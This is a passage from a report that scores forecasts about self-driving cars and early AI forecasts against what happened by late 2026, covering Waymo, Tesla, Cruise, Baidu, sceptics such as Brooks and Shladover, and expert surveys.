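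| Claim | Kind | Due | State when due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: complete autonomy at Tesla | Capability | About the end of 2017 | Driver assistance only | Driverless taxis in parts of several cities |
| Musk: new Teslas have Level 5 hardware | Capability | October 2016 | Unproven | Wrong for cars built in 2016 |
| Musk: Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Capability | End of 2017 | Not done | Tesla has not given the promised demonstration |
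| Urmson: Google commercialises its system | Deployment | 2020 | Public driverless taxis in part of the Phoenix area | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| Wang: Baidu mass-produces autonomous vehicles | Deployment | Mid-2021 | Taxis in four cities, mostly with safety drivers | Large driverless taxi service |
| BMW: highly and fully automated driving in series production | Deployment | 2021 | Driver assistance only | Level 3 reached buyers in 2024; no driverless fleet |
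| Foxx: people can get into an autonomous car | Deployment | August 2021 | True in part of the Phoenix area | True in many cities |
| Foxx: autonomous vehicles across the country | Deployment | 2021 | One metropolitan area | Partly true |
| Ford: high-volume Level 4 car in a taxi service | Deployment | End of 2021 | A few cars in Miami, with safety drivers | Ford has given up the plan |
| Zimmer: majority of Lyft rides | Deployment | September 2021 | Almost none | Far from a majority |
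| Business Insider: 10 million cars | Deployment | 2020 | True if driver assistance counts | A few thousand driverless cars in the United States |

### What happened between 2018 and 2024

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber relied on the employee in the driver's seat to intervene, but she had been watching a television programme on a phone.

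Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In December 2020 it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up that Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google. Uber received shares instead of cash and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, although news reports called it a sale.

Waymo began offering driverless rides to a small group of people in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. In October 2020 it opened the service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The cars had nobody in the driver's seat, though remote staff could send them guidance. Urmson's date for Google had proved right with less than three months to spare, and Foxx's answer to BuzzFeed News had also proved right, but both held only in a single area with wide roads and little rain.

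Tesla missed its dates. Its drive to New York did not take place in 2017, and The Verge reported in *Tesla still hasn’t completed its coast-to-coast autonomous drive* that the company was still calling it "upcoming" early the next year. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without having to take over. But Moss sat at the wheel throughout, ready to intervene, so the trip counts as driver assistance.

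The hardware claim fared worse because it covered cars customers were already buying. Tesla later removed the radar and ultrasonic sensors it had listed in 2016, and replaced the computer with a more powerful one in 2019. In January 2025, Musk conceded that the 2019 computer was not good enough either, and that Tesla would have to upgrade it for owners who had paid for full self-driving.

Baidu gave several target dates for self-driving cars between 2016 and 2020. Three months after Wang forecast mass production in five years, the company's chief financial officer gave the goal as 2020 (Fortune, 2016). In October 2017 Baidu agreed with the carmaker BAIC to aim for mass production at Level 4 by 2021 (Dou, 2017, *Baidu, BAIC Team Up to Mass Produce Level 4 Autonomous Cars*). The following March a Baidu executive expected "totally autonomous cars" on the roads in three to five years (AFP, 2018,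 *China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'*). In September 2020, four years after Wang's forecast, the company's chairman, Robin Li, again gave a five-year forecast, this time for full commercialisation (Zhang, 2020, *Baidu's Robin Li*). These statements are about slightly different things, so they are not simply one deadline slipping.

Baidu produced something close to its promised shuttle. By July 2018, Baidu and the bus-maker King Long had built about a hundred Level 4 minibuses, mostly for parks and other enclosed sites, though the plan had been for public roads. By mid-2021, the date Wang had given for mass production, Baidu's taxis had provided more than 400,000 rides in four Chinese cities, according to Traffic Technology Today (2021). Most had a safety driver on board.

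The American companies behind the two boldest taxi forecasts gave up developing the technology themselves. In April 2021, five months before Zimmer's deadline, Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million. Ford had backed the start-up Argo AI with $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen joined later. In December 2021, the last month of Ford's target year, a few Fords equipped with Argo's technology began taking passengers in Miami through Lyft's app, with steering wheels and safety drivers. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

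General Motors pursued driverless taxis for longer. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for them across the city at all hours. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

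Argo and Cruise both ran cars with nobody at the wheel on public streets in a few districts, a capability that many people had doubted in 2016. Their owners gave up because a taxi business would cost too much for too long and, in Cruise's case, because the company had also lost the regulator's trust. In the 2016 announcements, no company mentioned that a working system might not be worth running.

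### Growth from 2024 and the position in late 2026

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August, 200,000 in February 2025 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to figures collected in *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025). In 2026 the company reported more than 500,000, according to UA.News in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Growth has been fast, but doubling has taken longer each time. Weekly rides went from 50,000 to 100,000 in about three months and from 100,000 to 200,000 in about six, and the increase from 250,000 to 500,000 took longer still.

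Outsiders can check part of that total against data from California's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) discusses these data, which record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so total mileage overstates how much transport the service provides.

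Waymo had driverless robotaxis in 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In October 2025 one of its chief executives told people to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the latest public figure is about half that.

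The usual safety comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers comes from Waymo's own analysis. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes. These figures deserve some weight because companies have to report crashes to federal regulators, so other people can count them. But Waymo chose the human benchmark, and most of its driving has been on city streets. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as Waymo put more of them on the road.

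Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison between their death rate and the national one. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, so at the national rate there would have been only two or three deaths, and a difference of one or two could be luck.

Freeways have caused the most trouble. Waymo began taking paying passengers on them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, a first for the United States, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". In 2018, Baidu had expected highways to come first, with cars that drove themselves on major highways and handed control back to a person elsewhere.

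Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July with new software. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Before its cars can return to the state's freeways, Waymo has to satisfy the department that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. They still run on surface streets.

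These cars have also been recalled several times, usually for a software update. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 over the construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A separate recall covered cars that had driven into standing water.

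Tesla began taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each, according to UA.News's *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. It has since taken the employees out of many cars. The distance driven without an employee on board rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September, according to a company announcement covered in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla now reports a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish how many of those were driven with a supervisor on board. The service in the San Francisco Bay Area still runs with supervision.

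Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles in November, and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars may not be carrying passengers, so these counts do not show that Tesla's service is larger. About half of the Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. The public has been able to hail Cybercabs in Austin since September and in Dallas since 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into the Cybercab the day after its launch. Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy one and plans to make the first deliveries in December.

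Amazon's subsidiary Zoox was a year ahead of Tesla with a car of this kind, a small vehicle with no driver's seat or steering wheel. It opened a service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, and rides were free at first. Two months later it added rides in San Francisco for selected users. Zoox remains much smaller than Waymo.

The Chinese company Baidu started charging for rides without a safety driver in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a little over a year after Wang's deadline for mass production. In October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, while Young and colleagues estimated Waymo's total at about 350,000. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis. Goldman Sachs expects vehicle costs to stay lower in China than in the United States.

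### How late were Ford and Lyft?

Ford's deadline was the end of 2021. Waymo was running a public taxi service with Level 4 cars more than a year before then, so that part of the forecast came true if any company counts. Ford had also promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and the American public could not ride in one until Zoox opened in Las Vegas, three years and eight months after Ford's deadline.

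How far off Ford was about scale depends on what it meant by "high volumes". If 50,000 paid rides a week is enough, the industry reached that in May 2024, less than two and a half years late. If it means tens of thousands of vehicles, as it would for a carmaker, nobody in the United States has reached it almost five years after the deadline, since Waymo's whole fleet in June 2026 was smaller than 4,000. Ford itself will never reach either threshold with this programme.

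Zimmer's deadline was September 2021. Waymo opened its first public service 11 months earlier, but Zimmer had forecast that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Lyft's share is not public, so this report uses the share of the whole American ride-hailing market instead. Goldman Sachs put robotaxis at less than 1% of that market in 2025 and expected about 8% in 2030, well below the 20% that the median LEAP expert gave for that year. Goldman's forecast implies growth of about 90% a year. If that pace continued after 2030, the share would reach 55% in 2033, about 12 years after Zimmer's deadline. Growth normally slows as a market fills, so the delay would probably be longer.

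Lyft's forecast of a billion rides a year by 2025 was too high by a similar margin. Waymo, the largest American service, gave an estimated 350,000 rides a week that October, or about 18 million a year, which makes the forecast roughly 55 times too high.

Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, Zimmer's five-year forecast would count as correct if it came true within 18 months of its target date, between March 2020 and March 2023. The first public driverless taxis arrived in that period, but self-driving cars did not provide the majority of Lyft rides, so the forecast was wrong by that rule even if it comes true later.

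## What sceptical specialists predicted about self-driving cars

While Ford and Lyft were announcing dates in 2016, some engineers and roboticists publicly explained why such dates were unlikely to be met. Most of them expected limited driverless vehicles fairly soon. They disagreed with the companies about where the vehicles could drive and how fast their numbers would grow.

### Shladover's argument

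Shladover's June 2016 article in Scientific American starts from how rarely people crash. On American roads in 2011, a fatal crash happened about once in every 3.3 million hours of driving, and a crash causing injury about once in every 64,000 hours. At those rates, someone who drove an hour a day would go about 175 years between injury crashes and 9,000 years between fatal ones. Shladover took these figures as the minimum standard for an automated car. Everyday software falls far short of that standard, and although a frozen laptop is only a nuisance, a delay of a tenth of a second in traffic could be dangerous.

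Shladover compared cars with aircraft. An autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other planes and has tens of seconds to decide what to do. A car has to track dozens of vehicles and obstacles and respond within fractions of a second. Checking the software already accounted for half the cost of a new aircraft, and he expected a car's code to be orders of magnitude more complex. Engineers could prove mathematically that a very simple program would behave correctly, but were only beginning to work out how to do so for a large one. He concluded that fully automated driving would require basic breakthroughs in software engineering and signal processing.

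Sensors were a further difficulty because they must miss almost no hazards, yet must not make the car brake or swerve dangerously for harmless objects. Aircraft designers get reliability by duplicating equipment, which Shladover thought would make a family car too expensive. He also doubted that machine learning was the answer, because two identical cars would learn from different traffic and behave differently after a year. Even if someone built a safe system, proving its safety would take hundreds of millions or billions of miles of testing.

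All of these problems are easier to handle when a car only has to drive in limited conditions, so Shladover expected Level 4 vehicles within ten years but predicted that a car able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. He wrote that it might come sooner, "but not by much". He thought the most widespread Level 4 use in the first decade would be private cars driving themselves on mapped stretches of freeway, probably only in fair weather.

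That decade ended in June 2026. Shladover was right about slow shuttles, such as Baidu's minibuses, but wrong about which use would spread furthest. Private Level 4 cars on freeways are not in widespread use, while taxis, which he did not list, carry passengers through city centres. He had joked that where pedestrians might run into the road, people should probably walk or take the subway. The industry specialists who answered McKinsey's 2025 survey, *Where to next?*, expected taxis to be the first commercial use of Level 4, ahead of private cars.

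Two of his assumptions help explain the mistake. He was pricing a car for a private buyer, but a taxi carries paying passengers all day, and the fares can cover more expensive sensors. He also assumed each car would learn on its own, whereas Waymo sends software updates to its whole fleet, so its cars do not come to behave differently from one another.

Shladover's other doubts have held up better. He listed traffic police and emergency vehicles among the things that computers found hard, and Waymo must now satisfy California that its cars can handle emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. He also thought Level 3 might never succeed beyond slow traffic jams, because a driver who has stopped paying attention cannot take over quickly. Level 3 cars did reach buyers, but McKinsey found that specialists increasingly saw the feature as a niche product for premium cars. His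 2075 forecast for Level 5 cars can't be judged yet, because nobody has built one and the date is still 49 years away.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out the testing problem in detail in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a fatal accident. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *F*, that chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

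*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than people. If they were really 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the same level of confidence. The required distance grows as the cars' death rate gets closer to that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so establishing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles. Paddock told the press that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability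 (Fortune, 2016).

The calculation has held up well. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries but not in deaths. They drove most of that distance after the service opened to the public. Kalra and Paddock had called for other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests, but warned that even these might not establish safety before public use.

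However, the calculation did not forecast when driverless cars would arrive, and anyone who read it that way would have been too doubtful. Regulators did not demand statistical proof before the first rides. They let companies begin with small fleets, which is close to what Kalra and Paddock recommended when they proposed pilot studies and rules that could change as evidence came in. The long waiting times also depended on the assumed fleet size. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by June 2026, and that many cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in under four months. RAND also did not treat the lack of proof as a reason to keep the cars off the road. Its *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published the following year, argued that widespread use would bring more miles and faster gains in safety.

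### Two specialists at one hearing

Mary Cummings, who directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University and had advised several carmakers and Google, used RAND's figure in testimony to a US Senate committee on 15 March 2016. Her statement, *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), supported research on self-driving cars but objected to a rush to field systems that were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". She mainly criticised the evidence. Google had advertised two million miles of driving, which New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. She thought this typical of robotics, a field "where demonstrations are substituted for rigorous testing".

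Cummings gave no date, so her testimony can be judged only by the problems she named. Several of them later caused trouble. She mentioned standing water on roads, and Waymo has since recalled cars that drove into it. She doubted that the cars could follow a police officer's gestures, and in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. She also warned about hackers, fake satellite signals, and a $60 laser that could make a car detect objects that weren't there. None of the recalls and suspensions at Waymo and Cruise since then resulted from such an attack.

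Cummings's most accurate warning was that people supervising automation get bored and look for distraction. She and Jason Ryan, a doctoral student, made this argument in a 2014 article that she attached to the testimony. Their example was two airline pilots who overshot Minneapolis by about an hour because they were talking and using their laptops while the autopilot flew. The Uber employee supervising the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been watching television.

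Chris Urmson of Google testified at the same hearing. He had led the technical development of Google's cars for seven years (Urmson, 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*). Before that, he was director of technology for the team that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by an American military research agency. He was therefore as much a specialist as Cummings. He hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, and this happened in one part of the Phoenix area. That does not make Cummings wrong, because she was talking about widespread deployment, which did not exist in 2016 or 2020.

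### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners. His predictions are easier to score than those of the other sceptics because he published dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. Brooks wrote, in a line reprinted by ArcaMax, that deploying something at scale is "even harder" than making it work.

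Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen. The table lists the main ones on driverless cars.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Not before | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode | 2021 | Nothing by that date | Right |
| Such a lane with faster, more closely spaced cars | 2024 | Nothing by that date | Right |
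| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 or 2022 | Waymo opened in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas | Not due, probably right |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up points in one major US city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service appears to qualify | Wrong by about eight years, unless remote help disqualifies it |
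| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has done so | Earliest date almost certainly right, latest date in doubt |

Many people disagreed with Brooks's "not before" forecasts, so they were harder to get right than forecasts nobody disputes. He kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars, mostly by executives, as they stood in 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of the predicted events should have happened by the end of 2025 and that none had. In April 2019 Musk announced that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks (2020) recalls agreeing on Twitter with Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, that the two of them would eat every such taxi in existence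 at the end of 2020. Tesla did not carry its first taxi passengers until 2025.

His best forecast was the ten-city one. It named 2025 as the earliest possible year, and the event came in 2026, so he was right by a small margin. Read literally, the forecast also required cars that people would drive themselves at other times, and Waymo's service doesn't use such cars. On that reading the event still hasn't happened, and "not before 2025" is still right.

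Whether Brooks's forecast for the first taxi service was too pessimistic depends on whether suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city. In January 2020 he refused to count Waymo's trial in Chandler, because Chandler was only the country's 84th-largest city, riders needed approval, the cars stopped running when it rained, and a person monitored every ride remotely. Waymo opened the service to the public that October, which removed one of these objections. Brooks's 2020 review gives 2022 as the earliest year for such a service, and his 2026 reviews give 2021, although he writes that he has not changed the original entries. The October 2020 opening came before both years.

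Brooks noted in January 2026, when reviewing his 50-city forecast, that Waymo had been in five cities the year before and planned to double that. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. In July, he marked the forecast correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). Waymo has since grown faster than he assumed. It is in 15 metropolitan areas and would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50 cities, or less if one area can count as several cities, as the Phoenix area might because it contains both Phoenix and Chandler. Brooks will still probably be right. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, which suggests that his date may even have been too early.

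He has been too optimistic before. He expected some city to remove human drivers from a large district by 2031, and now considers that forecast in serious danger of being wrong. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In January 2026, he judged that his forecasts overall had been slightly too optimistic.

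Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis with arbitrary pick-up points, which he had not expected before 2032. His forecast looked safe at the start of 2024, after California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a Los Angeles Times column about his scorecard, suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated". But by May Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and in January 2025 Brooks conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels" like the one he had forecast.

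More recently, Brooks underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its taxis without steering wheels were years away from any realistic deployment and might never arrive, but eight months later the public could hail them in Austin. The service is small and under federal investigation, so he may still be right that it will not matter much.

### Does remote help count?

Brooks does not accept that Waymo has beaten his 2032 date. He argues that the companies promised cars that would drive themselves but delivered cars that depend on people whom passengers never see. In the July review, he describes three groups of these workers. Customer agents answer calls from passengers. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as telling one to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to cars that are stuck, for example because a passenger left a door open.

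A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars depend on remote staff. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. In a statement that Brooks quotes, the company said it had set up these checks when its fleet was smaller and was now changing them.

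The 2018 forecast included no rule about remote help. It referred to a "driverless" taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", and in his comment beside it Brooks gave Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis as the standard. But he raised the objection before he lost. On 1 January 2019, before Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

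Operating a car remotely is different from advising it, though. Brooks accepts that sending a high-level command is not the same as taking the wheel, but he argues that a car that needs such help still falls short of Level 4. Shladover's 2016 summary of Level 4, a system that "does not rely on a fallible human for backup", leaves some room for that reading, but the more precise 2021 edition of SAE International's standard contradicts it. The standard separates remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice so that a vehicle can continue its trip. A Level 4 car may receive assistance, because its own system still does all the driving and has to reach a safe stop if no help comes. Needing people's help to keep moving, as the cars did during the power cut, therefore does not rule out Level 4.

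In July Brooks also relaxed his own rule, deciding that services with remote helpers would count towards the 50 cities as long as no safety driver sat in the front. To his credit, this made his forecast easier to disprove. But if Waymo's taxis count as driverless for that forecast, they should also count for the 2032 one.

A smaller complaint of his fits the forecast's original wording better. Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door, so the pick-up and drop-off points are not quite arbitrary. That might justify calling the forecast wrong by seven years instead of eight, but it was still wrong.

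Remote human help matters more to the cost of a ride than to whether a car counts as driverless. A driverless taxi saves money mainly by not paying a driver, and paying remote helpers reduces that saving. Brooks reports a belief that the cars need advice every few miles, but the companies do not advertise the rate, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the saving is left. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable.

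### Surveys of the industry

Individual sceptics, like famous announcements, are a biased sample. Every two years, McKinsey has asked a wider group of specialists to predict dates for self-driving cars. In 2021, for the first survey, *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, it questioned 75 executives from car, transport and software companies working on autonomous driving. They had inside knowledge and a stake in success, and those at start-ups were more optimistic than those at traditional companies. The later surveys were *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* in 2023 and a third in 2025.

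| Survey year | Taxis at large scale | Driverless trucks | Level 4 private cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | On highways by 2024 or 2025 |
| 2023 | By 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | In cities by 2030 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | In cities by 2032 |

On average, the predicted dates slipped by two to three years between the 2021 and 2023 surveys and by another one to two years between 2023 and 2025, a total of three to five years of delay in four years. In 2021 the respondents thought large-scale taxi services were at least five years away, and in 2025 they still thought so. The size of the last slip depends on which report one reads. In 2023 McKinsey gave the date for taxis as "by 2030", but in 2025 it restated that answer as 2029 in order to report a slip of one year.

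Only the forecast for private cars on highways has clearly reached its date, and it was wrong. The 2021 answer for taxis, "2026 or later", has no end date, so it cannot prove too early, and McKinsey did not define "large scale". McKinsey also published expected dates without probabilities, so nobody can measure how well calibrated the executives were. The surveys do show that people inside the industry were still too optimistic well after 2016, when the first announcements had already plainly failed.

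They also misjudged the main obstacle. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% named regulation as the biggest bottleneck, but by 2025, after Argo shut down and Cruise's taxi business ended, the main concern was high costs. Executives in 2023 had estimated that a robotaxi would need more than $5 billion of investment before its first commercial launch, about twice the 2021 estimate.

### The driverless share of ride-hailing

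LEAP avoided the vague term "large scale" by asking what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027 and 2030, counting only vehicles at Level 4 or above. The organisers told panelists that the share had been 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert answered 7.3% for 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, answered 2.2%, and explained why to Reynolds in the interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

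The forecasts of 7.3% and 2.2% differ because they assume different growth rates. Mayland concluded from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis that the share was doubling each year, and three doublings turn 0.27% into 2.2%. To reach 7.3% in the same time, the share would have to triple each year. The two forecasts for 2030 are close, at 17.3% for Mayland and 20% for the median expert, so the experts expected much faster growth at first, followed by slower growth.

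Mayland first checked whether SAE International had often changed its definition of Level 4 and whether Tesla and others would publish figures as openly as Waymo. He then imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Musk turned many existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once. It might be too high if an accident led to a backlash, since a year without growth makes a big difference to a number that doubles every year. He suspected that the experts had linked deployment too closely to progress in AI. He compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each set of regulations.

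The 2027 question is still open, but ride counts give a good idea of where it is heading. When the share was 0.27%, Waymo was probably giving about 150,000 rides a week, midway between its totals for August 2024 and February 2025. If the whole market has stayed the same size, Mayland's forecast needs about 1.2 million driverless rides a week and the experts' forecast about 4 million. Waymo's latest figure is a little over 500,000. Tesla and Zoox add far fewer, and some of Tesla's cars still carry an employee.

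Growth from 150,000 to 500,000 in about two years is slightly slower than doubling each year. Another year at the same pace would bring the share to about 1.6%. Mayland's forecast may therefore be somewhat too high, but for the experts' forecast to be right, driverless rides would have to increase eightfold in a year. Waymo's loss of the freeways makes that even less likely.

One superforecaster's answer is weak evidence about superforecasters in general, and LEAP's experts mostly know about AI, economics and policy rather than transport. Even so, the specialists expected too much in this case, and an outsider who extended the recent trend came closer. Specialists in the wind power surveys had expected too little.

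### Which doubts were too strong

The sceptics were right that a car able to drive anywhere was far off, and that a working demonstration would not quickly lead to a large service. Shladover and Brooks were both wrong about self-driving taxis in large cities. These arrived years before Brooks thought possible, and Shladover did not include them among the uses he expected within a decade. Both had spent their careers on closely related problems, so their error wasn't due to ignorance.

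A better explanation is that the specialists were forecasting when engineers would solve certain problems, while Waymo found ways to run a service without fully solving them. Shladover assumed that sensors had to be cheap enough for a family car. Brooks, in his 2018 notes on the ten-city forecast, thought a key sign would be sensors cheap enough to be worth putting in a car that a person also drives. Waymo put its sensors in taxis that nobody else drives, kept the cars inside mapped areas, and paid people to help when the cars got stuck. Google's money may have let Waymo pay for technology that was too expensive for a car sold to the public.

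The expense remains, and it helped to close Argo and end Cruise's taxi business. This is why the same doubts could be wrong by years about when self-driving taxis would reach their first city and still be roughly right about when they would reach their fiftieth.

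## Surveys of AI researchers scored against outcomes

Forecasts about AI in general are much older than forecasts about driverless taxis, and the early ones are notorious for being too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Ten years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

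Some of the most quoted claims from this period are weaker evidence than they seem. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

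The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's predictions before their deadlines had passed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that the chess program Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He found the same pattern in translation and problem solving, with quick success on easy cases followed by years of little progress. He argued that people can notice a promising move without checking every alternative, tell essential features from accidental ones, and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. He thought significant progress on tasks requiring these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

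Muehlhauser considers this critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Taken literally, Dreyfus's conclusion was wrong, because today's language models handle ambiguous sentences on digital computers. They learn to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time. Like Shladover on driverless cars, Dreyfus identified real obstacles but did not foresee how engineers would get around them.

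The founders were also not typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was further away than the median in almost every survey since. That median implied 2022, which was too early, but the respondents were far more cautious than Simon.

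### Experts and non-experts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, the best-known study of old AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that expertise made no difference. Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they classified 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions and two-fifths of the others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

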